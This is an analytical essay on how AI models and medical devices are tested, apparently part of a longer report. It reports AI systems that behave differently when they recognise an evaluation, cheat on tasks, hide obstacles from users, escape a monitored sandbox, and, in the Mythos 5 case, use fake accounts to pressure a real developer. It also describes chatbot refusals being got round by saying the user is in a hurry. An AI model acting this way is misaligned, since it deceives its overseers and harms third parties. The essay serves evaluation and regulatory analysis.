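Voting questions are a useful test of coverage because they are rare for most of the year, suddenly become common in November and usually have a checkable answer. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covers 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers used the exact wording of popular searches from Google's autocomplete. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Error rates varied more by product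 than by question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten, so the average for all seven products doesn't describe any of these three well.

The nonprofit also asked four of its questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a false deadline but less useful to the voter than a correct answer, and an error rate calculated only from the answers given wouldn't include it.

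Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with those from the website and found them comparable.

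Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. The company had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and a test through the developer interface wouldn't necessarily include such a change. The same issue had already come up in a January 2024 test described in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, in which about 50 experts rated five models' answers to voters' questions and found half of the answers inaccurate. They also used developer interfaces, and noted that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots. The nonprofit's comparison makes it less likely that the interface explains an error rate of one in three, but two configurations can be comparable overall and still differ on voting deadlines. Testers could find out whether the interface matters by asking the same voting questions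 through both the developer interface and the chatbot and publishing the two error rates.

NPR ran a separate test of five chatbots, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five declined to recommend candidates at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. The independent voter got no recommendations. A test that stopped after one message, or that used only the independent voter, would have missed these recommendations.

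OpenAI responded that the experiment tried to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic cited its figure of 0.01%. Both points are fair, because NPR's few conversations can't show how often voters receive such lists. But they do show that someone without technical skill could easily overcome the refusals by saying something that many real users might say.

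### When the model recognizes the test

All these gaps arise because people used the model in cases the testers didn't choose. Evaluation awareness creates a different gap. Even when a test matches real use in task, language and length, the model can behave differently than it would in real use if it detects that it is being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described how several properties that had made AI systems easier to oversee were weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the details. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

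The 96% figure makes it hard to predict behavior in real use from test results. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its failure rate in a test is a weighted average of its rates with and without suspicion. Suppose it fails in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and 10% of those where it doesn't. With suspicion in 96% of runs, the test would show a failure rate of about 1.4%. If the model were suspicious in only 5% of real use, the rate there would be about 9.6%. The numbers other than 96% are invented, but they show how a test can measure its own runs accurately and still understate failures in real use. In 300 runs, the model would state no suspicion in only about 12. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 12, its true failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 22%.

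But the figure alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in real use. The model may consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is. The figure also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, which depends on how often it has the same thought in ordinary work. If it wondered about being tested in 90% of real conversations, the thought would be almost useless as a clue, but if it did so in 5%, the thought would be 19 times as common in tests as in real use. A model might also notice a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

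Cheema criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested without estimating how that awareness changed its behavior. Anthropic did come closer to measuring an effect when it examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. This is stronger evidence that awareness matters than the 96% figure, but it doesn't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

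Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test can also understate its awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The runs in which a model states no suspicion therefore include some in which it recognized the test. Those runs may also be more realistic or differ in other ways, so testers can't measure the effect of awareness simply by comparing them with the runs in which the model mentions a test.

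To isolate the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested, researchers have to change that awareness and leave the task alone. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which removing the awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. This is good evidence that tests can make models look safer than they are, although the size of the effect will differ between models. Apollo Research (2026), the evaluation company where Hobbhahn works, argues that outside testers need access to models' internal workings to run such checks. Without that access, they may be unable to complete an evaluation. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, notes that Apollo gave Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment.

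AISI faces the same limit in its own tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to do so. AISI called this encouraging, but it tested only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had changed their behavior.

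A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behavior worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model that mistakes real life for a test could do the same in ordinary use. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as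 important evidence of a problem, even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

Good behavior by a model that is aware it is being tested is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Only a test that changes the models' awareness without changing their training could settle this.

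### What a scenario average can support

Even if a model behaves naturally in a test, its average score depends on which scenarios the testers chose. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. If each scenario has the same number of runs, the average sets a minimum on how many scenarios the cheating came from:

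| Model | Runs with cheating | Fewest scenarios that could produce this rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

High average rates are more informative than low ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, because even cheating every time in 15 would give an average of only 60%. It clearly has a broad tendency to cheat on tasks like these. But GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% could mean that it cheats very rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would need to know which is true.

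Small differences between models are also less certain than thousands of runs might suggest. Repeated runs of one scenario are like repeated readings from one oximeter volunteer, so the relevant sample size for a claim about new situations is 25 scenarios. Suppose the difference between two models' cheating rates varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then extends about 4 points either side, slightly more than the 3.9-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. The 62-point gap between the best and worst models would still be clear with much greater variation. The interval applies only to situations like the ones Gray Swan chose, which aren't a random sample of office work.

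Testers also can count only the cheating they detect. In its study of cheating during evaluations, AISI warned that its rates were lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss some instances. A model that hides its cheating well would have a lower measured rate than one that cheats as often but hides it less well.

The cases testers leave out of the denominator can matter as much. In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an enclosed computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2, with safeguards off, succeeded without an alarm. As 凤凰网科技 explains, this figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of runs.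 That is closer to how often this version would escape undetected when told to, though 45% is the right figure for judging the monitor.

### Why developers search for the worst case

Developers can reply that much of this misses the purpose of safety testing. Their most important tests are for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and a person who wants that help won't send a representative sample of prompts. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, random testing would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. A skilled attacker might find it in a day, then keep using it and share it with others. For this kind of harm, the average failure rate is almost irrelevant, and developers are right to have experts look for the worst case.

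The reply doesn't cover harms that arise without an attacker. The people whom GPT-4o encouraged in bad decisions weren't trying to break anything, and neither is someone asking for a registration deadline. If a million people each asked one such question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, 59,000 people could be misled. The harm to each would be real, though far less serious than that from a weapon. Experts searching for catastrophic misuse would have no reason to check whether a model gives the wrong deadline for Michigan.

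Worst-case search also doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. Stokel-Walker's test showed that a persistent user could get an election manipulation plan from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's sample suggested that requests violating its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of US conversations, or at most about five of the 250,000. The test gives Anthropic a reason to repair the safeguard, and the sample helps it estimate how many people are trying to get past it. The sample can't replace the test, because a single success could do great harm even if attempts are rare.

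Each method can also guide the other. OpenAI might have learned from a random sample of real conversations, examined with users' privacy protected, that people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Experts could then have searched that area for the worst responses, and testers could have measured how often ordinary users received them. To measure this affordably, testers can oversample conversations with children or people in crisis, then weight each group's failure rate by its actual share of use to estimate the overall rate. They should also publish each group's rate.

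## Clearance by comparison with an earlier product

Nobody can test a new product in every use it will have, so companies often compare it with an older one. US device makers have done this through the 510(k) route since 1976. The FDA decides whether the new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called its predicate. In short, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective.

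Proof of safety, by contrast, requires evidence that the device's own risks are acceptable, given its benefits, for the people who will use it. A finding of equivalence can provide that evidence only if someone already has such evidence about the predicate. Otherwise, the finding shows that the new device is about as good as a device of unknown quality.

The comparison also doesn't strictly require a new device to be no worse than its predicate. In 2018 the FDA announced guidance on weighing benefits and risks in equivalence decisions, including cases where a new device carries more risk than its predicate but offers equal or greater benefit. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro defends the system as the right approach for most devices. He has a good case when the predicate has a long, well-documented record, because a side-by-side test is then a cheap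 way to find out whether a new version has made anything worse.

### How small steps add up

Suppose 3% of patients with a certain hip implant need it replaced within five years, and a regulator accepts any successor whose rate is at most one percentage point higher than its predicate's. The first successor could have a rate of 4%, and the second, compared with the first, could have a rate of 5%. The tenth could have a rate of 13%, ten points higher than the original, even though every successor met the rule. In general, if each of *n* successors can be worse than the one before it by *d*, the last can be worse than the original by *n × d*.

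A regulator can't avoid this by setting the margin to zero, because tests can miss small differences. If the true failure rates are 5% for the old implant and 6% for the new one, a study of 1,000 patients with each has only about a one-in-six chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A regulator that treats "no significant difference" as equivalence would usually clear the worse implant, which could then become the predicate for the next one.

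Ten points is the worst case. If each step changed the failure rate at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the typical change after ten steps would be about three points in either direction. Engineers also try to improve their products. But a consistent trend, such as making each version a little cheaper to produce or one part slightly larger, can raise the failure rate at every step.

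The other weakness of comparison is that similarity in tested properties is no direct evidence of similarity in untested ones. Two hip implants may wear equally slowly in a laboratory machine while particles from one inflame the surrounding tissue. A company can also cite several predicates and match a different feature to each, even if no earlier device had all those features together.

In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the chain of predicates behind the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found a network of 50 devices in 15 of the agency's product categories, including older devices in the categories for surgical gauze and operating tables. A change of category shows that the technology changed, not that it harmed anyone. Lefkovich and Rothenberg think laboratory testing controls the risk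 from small changes in most cases. However, they cite an earlier study of robotic surgical systems in which only 7.3% of clearances included clinical data and 27.9% included no supporting data.

### The DePuy ASR XL hip

In a conventional hip replacement, the surgeon fixes a stem into the thighbone, attaches a ball (the femoral head) to it, and places a matching cup in the pelvis. The ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, had a metal ball and a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study.

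Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, the high-risk class that normally needs premarket approval (PMA). But under the 1976 law, the FDA explains, types of Class III device already on the market could keep using the 510(k) route until the agency required PMA for them. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing this transition. In December 2012, 19 types of Class III device could still get 510(k) clearance.

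In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 femoral heads and sleeves. DePuy used what the researchers call a "split predicate". According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the company matched the implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and head sizes to earlier devices, but no earlier device had combined all three. The head sizes were also larger than the ones DePuy compared them to.

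The chain ended in three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had long been off the market because their patients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. The law still allowed them as predicates, because a device loses that eligibility only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. A device that its maker withdraws voluntarily remains eligible. Jeffrey Shuren, then the head of the FDA's device center, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept such predicates.

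Meanwhile, Australia's national joint registry, which records nearly every hip replacement in the country, had been publishing warnings about ASR products. DePuy sold two there: the ASR XL and a resurfacing version that caps the patient's own femoral head with metal instead of replacing it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The registry publishes concerns about ASR resurfacing |
| 2007 | The registry finds that ASR resurfacing has more than twice the revision rate of other resurfacing implants |
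| July 2008 | The FDA clears the ASR XL |
| September 2008 | The registry reports a high revision rate for the ASR XL |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both products in Australia, citing "declining demand" |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both products worldwide |

A revision is a further operation to replace all or part of an implant. de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) analyzed 4,406 Australian operations with the ASR XL and estimated that 9.3% of the implants needed revision within five years (95% confidence interval 7.3% to 11.9%), compared with 3.4% for other conventional hips. The ASR XL also did significantly worse than other metal-on-metal hips, so its metal joint can't be the whole explanation. Even higher five-year rates in the registry for England and Wales, about 13% for the ASR XL and 12% for the resurfacing version, prompted the worldwide recall (Healio, *DePuy recalls ASR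 Hip System due to revision rates*, 2010). By then about 93,000 people had received one of the two devices, according to Graves's *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011).

A clinical trial could have found the problem, but it would have taken years. At the Australian revision rates, a trial would need to follow about 265 patients in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the Australian registry already showed a higher revision rate for the ASR nine months after surgery, but the difference was smaller then, so a trial would need more patients to detect it that early. Even a five-year delay might have been reasonable for an implant meant to last for decades, when surgeons already had alternatives with a 3.4% revision rate.

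The 510(k) process was not solely to blame. Graves points out that Australia didn't require clinical evidence specific to a new hip implant either, and surgeons there had been using the ASR XL since 2004. Regulators in both countries allowed a new combination of features to be implanted without anyone studying how it performed in patients. The case shows that a chain of comparisons can start from a bad product and end with an untested combination. It doesn't show the gradual, one-point-at-a-time decline of the earlier example, because nobody measured revision rates at each of the 95 links. The FDA began requiring PMA for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

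### Women and implant size

Metal-on-metal implants failed more often in women, but women also tend to receive smaller implants, so it is hard to tell whether sex or size is responsible. Most of the evidence that separates sex from size comes from hip resurfacing. Prosser, Yates and colleagues (2010), in *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*, analyzed 12,093 resurfacings of all brands in the Australian registry. After they adjusted for age, women's revision rate was 2.2 times men's. About 65% of women had received a head smaller than 50 millimeters, and when the researchers also adjusted for head size, the ratio fell to 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3). Small heads also did worse within each sex. In the registry's report (AOANJRR, 2008), the revision rate for heads under 50 millimeters was 3.2 times that for larger heads among women and 2.7 times among men.

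Later evidence suggests that head size explains most of the gap between women and men, but not all of it. Australia's National Joint Replacement Registry (2011) found a small additional risk in women that was independent of head size. In England and Wales, *Failure rates of metal-on-metal hip resurfacings* (2012) estimated five-year revision rates of 6.1% for women and 4.1% for men among 55-year-olds with a 46-millimeter head. The rate was 8.3% for women with a 42-millimeter head and 2.6% for men with a 54-millimeter head. *Hip resurfacing arthroplasty*, a Finnish study of 4,401 hips, also found twice the revision rate in women but, unlike the English and Welsh study, found no benefit from larger heads.

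Adjusting for size helps engineers find the cause, but it doesn't improve women's results. A woman with a small hip joint can't choose a larger one, so the unadjusted figure is closer to the risk she faces. A company that reported only the adjusted ratio of 1.0 could truthfully claim that sex made no difference while women were having twice as many repeat operations.

In conventional hips like the ASR XL, which have a stem, larger heads by contrast were found to fail sooner. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012) covered 31,171 stemmed metal-on-metal implants. For 60-year-old men, the five-year revision rate was 3.2% with a 28-millimeter head and 5.1% with a 52-millimeter head. For younger women, the rate was 6.1% with a 46-millimeter metal-on-metal hip, compared with 1.6% for a 28-millimeter metal head in a plastic cup.

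A likely reason is the taper, the junction where the head fits onto the stem, which resurfacing implants don't have. A larger head gets better coverage from the cup, which reduces wear on the joint surface, but it also exerts more leverage on the taper, which can move slightly, corrode and shed metal. Reito, Elo and colleagues (2015), in *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD*, followed 225 ASR XL hips with heads over 50 millimeters at a Finnish hospital and estimated that 52% would last eight years without revision. Among patients with one such implant, each additional 2 millimeters of head diameter raised the risk of a harmful reaction to metal debris by about 16%, but the effect disappeared when the team included patients with two implants. They also cite earlier work on the ASR XL in which both the smallest and the largest heads had more of these reactions.

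This makes it hard to say how much worse the ASR XL itself was for women. Only 15 of the 196 patients in the Finnish study were women, and its estimate of the effect of sex ranges from a 37% lower risk to a risk five times as high. The findings do show that a comparison can mislead, because the two ASR products had the same kind of metal joint, but the conventional implant also depended on the taper, and good results for large resurfacing heads gave no evidence about that part.

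### Predicates with recalls

Two studies published in *JAMA* in January 2023 examined many devices to see how often a bad predicate leads to a bad device. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) began with 156 devices that were cleared through 510(k) and had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall.

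That percentage is hard to interpret by itself because it doesn't show how often safe devices used such predicates, so the researchers also compared later generations of devices. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices descended from matched predicates without one (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). The absolute risk may still be modest. About 0.8% of devices cleared between 2008 and 2017 had a Class I recall, and 6.4 times that is about 5%.

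In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), Everhart and colleagues studied 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 11.4% of them for Class I or Class II problems. The probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8) for devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. Only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, cited such predicates. Recalls were also more common among devices that cited more predicates, which fits the concern about split predicates, and among devices that relied on newer predicates, perhaps because problems with a newer product have had less time to emerge.

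These associations could arise even if predicates don't pass on flaws. A new infusion pump will usually have another infusion pump as its predicate. If pumps are complicated and dangerous when they fail, both will have more recalls than a bandage would, whether or not they share a defect. The matched controls in the first study should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The same company may also have made both products, either in the same badly run factory or while reporting problems more readily than its competitors.

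Eric Henry, who advises device companies at the law firm King & Spalding, made a different objection in *Expert* (Schmitt, 2023). He said that a company may have fixed the problem that caused the predicate's recall, and that many recalls are only corrections. He is right that a recall in a predicate's history doesn't necessarily make it a poor reference. His other argument is weaker. He said a predicate counts as safe and effective because it is on the market with clearance, but the critics dispute that clearance shows this.

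The cause of a recall matters more than the fact of one. A new device can inherit a fragile design, but it can't inherit a single bad batch from someone else's factory. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance document, partly reflects this. It advises companies to choose predicates that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established methods;
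- meet or exceed expected safety and performance;
- have no unresolved safety problems related to use or design;
- have had no design-related recall.

The advice is non-binding and doesn't change the legal test, so a company could still cite a predicate that fails all four criteria. Everhart told the University of Minnesota that manufacturers should explain why their device doesn't share a recalled predicate's safety problem. That modest requirement would have forced DePuy to explain why its hip would do better than three that surgeons had abandoned.

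In the study of devices from 2008 to 2017 described earlier, companies recalled 84 of 310 PMA devices (27.1%) and 3,012 of 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearance (10.7%). Defenders of the 510(k) process can cite this difference, but PMA devices are riskier to begin with, so the figures can't show what would have happened if the same devices had gone through the other route.

### Reference models in the EU code

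AI developers also argue that a new model is safe to release by comparing it with an earlier one, called a reference model. The European Union included a version of this comparison in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code applies separately to each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

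Under the code, an earlier model can be a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it has completed the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

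1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, quick-to-run benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin. (These benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so a lower score is safer.)
3. There are no known differences in its design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to materially increase the risk.

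If the new model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to arrange the independent outside evaluation that the code normally calls for with that risk. This exemption is sensible for a smaller or weaker version of a well-studied model.

The code partly protects against chains of comparisons. On a natural reading, a model that skipped part of the assessment because it was similar to another hasn't completed the full assessment, so it can't become the next reference. If a reference model loses its status, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the steps they skipped. A 510(k) device, by contrast, keeps its clearance when its predicate turns out to be dangerous.

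But the code also has an exemption much like the one in the 1976 device law. A model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 can be a reference without having completed the full assessment. The other conditions still apply, and models that old are much less capable than today's, so a developer can't easily use one to justify a new frontier model. The exemption matters more for smaller models.

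The third condition depends on what the developer knows, so "no known differences" could mean that staff looked carefully and found none, or that they never looked. Benchmarks of dangerous knowledge can show reasonably well that a new model has no more knowledge of pathogens than an old one. They are much worse at showing that it is no more likely to deceive its users, because deception depends on what the model tends to do rather than on what it can do.

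### When developers retest a model

Companies have had their own rules for when a new version needs full testing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques.

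The best part of that rule is that it compares each new model with the last fully assessed one, not with the model just before it. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.3, no single update comes close to a fourfold increase, but the sixth passes that threshold because the total increase since the last full assessment is then 1.3⁶, or about 4.8. The six-month limit also catches improvements that are not reflected in compute.

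The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered every new frontier model the company planned to release. It covered incremental updates and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones only if their abilities had increased unexpectedly. It also covered changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant the earlier reports no longer applied.

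Rules of this kind are triggered by jumps in ability, which is reasonable for risks like cyberattacks, but they can miss changes in behavior. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was incremental, and a test for dangerous new abilities would not have caught it. A developer needs a second trigger for repeating behavioral tests, such as any change to the training signal, that applies even when the model has not become more capable.

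The April 2025 framework also let OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. This is partly reasonable, because a safeguard on one model achieves less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if several companies adopted such a rule, each could cite the last one to lower its standards. Standards across the industry could then fall a long way through a series of small steps, just as a device can end up very different from the first predicate in its chain.

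### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). On most of its alignment tests, the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

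The comparison revealed the problem because OpenAI tested for this particular behavior and reported the results separately. The summary "about the same on most tests" would have been accurate but useless to a company that needs to know when an agent hasn't finished its work. An agent that works around a missing file without telling the user may hand over a report based on incomplete data. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, but customers may be using the models in other products without those instructions.

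Equal scores also mean less if the new model is better at recognizing tests. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model recognizes a test in half of its runs and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Its measured rate is 5.5%. If a new model recognizes a test in 80% of its runs and misbehaves in 1% of those and 23.5% of the rest, its measured rate is also 5.5%, although it is more than twice as likely to misbehave when it doesn't recognize a test. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but equal scores can't rule it out.

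Two months earlier, by contrast, OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

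An absolute limit is a standard that a model must meet regardless of its predecessor, and here it led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision also kept a poor model from becoming the next reference, because OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the version it had released. Almost any competent successor would probably have looked like an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra. The 510(k) rules gave DePuy more freedom, because its chain of comparisons could depend on hips that nobody would have implanted by 2008.

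OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have decided the other way. One cancelled release is good evidence that the company was willing to give something up this time, but weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to release a better model.

### Four ways to limit the drift

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline, where the developer compares each new version with both the previous one and a single older version that has had a full assessment. The total worsening then can't exceed the margin allowed against that older version, however many versions follow. An absolute limit also caps the failure rate itself. The table shows five invented versions of a product under all three rules.

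| Version | Failure rate | At most 1 point worse than the last | At most 2 points worse than the first | At most 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | – | – | Pass |
| B | 5.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | 6.6% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D | 7.4% | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| E | 8.2% | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |

A fixed baseline is harder to maintain for AI models than for hip implants. Benchmarks become less useful as models learn to solve them, so a developer will want to run new tests that didn't exist when it assessed the old model. It can still compare the two models if it keeps the old one and runs the new tests on both. This takes some computing time and storage, but very little compared with training a frontier model.

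Absolute limits avoid the problem of a bad starting point because they don't depend on a predecessor. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) adopted one for hips in 2014, when it recommended only implants with an actual or projected revision rate of 5% or less at ten years. The ASR XL had exceeded that rate within five years. Decades of registry data show what good hip implants achieve, but nobody has a comparable basis for deciding how often an AI agent may conceal a failure, so a developer's first limits will be partly arbitrary. The developer can set separate limits for the most harmful behaviors and tighten them as models improve. Limits also need to apply to important subgroups, as pulse oximeters illustrate.

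A third remedy is to let old references expire. The FDA considered this in 2018, when it proposed publicizing devices cleared by comparison with predicates more than ten years old, but it dropped the focus on age after public comments. The FDA explains that an older implant may have long-term safety data that a newer one lacks, while a recent software predicate is more likely to have modern security features. Everhart's finding that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls supports the agency's decision to drop the age focus, at least for devices in general.

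Age is a better reason for suspicion with AI models than with medical devices. A two-year-old assessment predates new ways of attacking models and may rest on the assumption that the model can't browse the web or spend money. An expiry date alone would still be crude, so it makes more sense to stop using a model as a reference after a specific event, such as a serious incident, a newly discovered way around its safeguards or a major change in how people use it, with a time limit as a backstop.

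The fourth remedy is agreement in advance on what may change. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022, through predetermined change control plans. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes them as a novel mechanism for devices that evolve after deployment. The manufacturer submits a plan along with its original application, and once the FDA authorizes it, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a plan contain:

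- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, with the criteria it must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan's protocol could forbid release unless the retrained software met minimum detection rates on a separate set of images, overall and for each sex and type of scanner. Because the company commits to the criteria beforehand, it can't lower them after seeing a disappointing result. It also can't use the plan to give the software a new intended use.

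The law also has a rule against drift. A later device can use as its predicate only the version the FDA originally reviewed and authorized, not a version the company changed under its plan.

An AI developer could adopt such a plan without waiting for a regulator. It might list routine changes, such as new default instructions or further safety training, publish the tests and limits for each, and always compare the updated model with the last one that was fully assessed. Such a plan could have covered OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. If it had included a limit on sycophancy, it could have blocked the update despite the favorable user ratings. The approach is a poor fit for a new frontier model, which would still need its own full assessment because the developer can't fully predict its abilities before training it.

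## Surveillance after sale and why it misses subgroup failures

Post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analyzing evidence about a device after it goes on sale, can cover patients and situations that a premarket test left out. A device might have 300 users in its trial and a million afterward. But surveillance can detect a subgroup failure among the extra users only if someone records how the device performed and for whom, and methods differ greatly in how well they capture that information.

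| Method | Source of evidence | Number of devices in use |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reporting | Manufacturers, hospitals, doctors and patients report problems they notice | Unknown |
| Registry | An organization records every patient who gets a certain type of device, and what happens later | Known |
| Required post-approval study | A manufacturer follows a group of patients as a condition of FDA approval | Known for the study group |
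| Active monitoring | Analysts routinely search health records and insurance claims | Known if the records identify the device |

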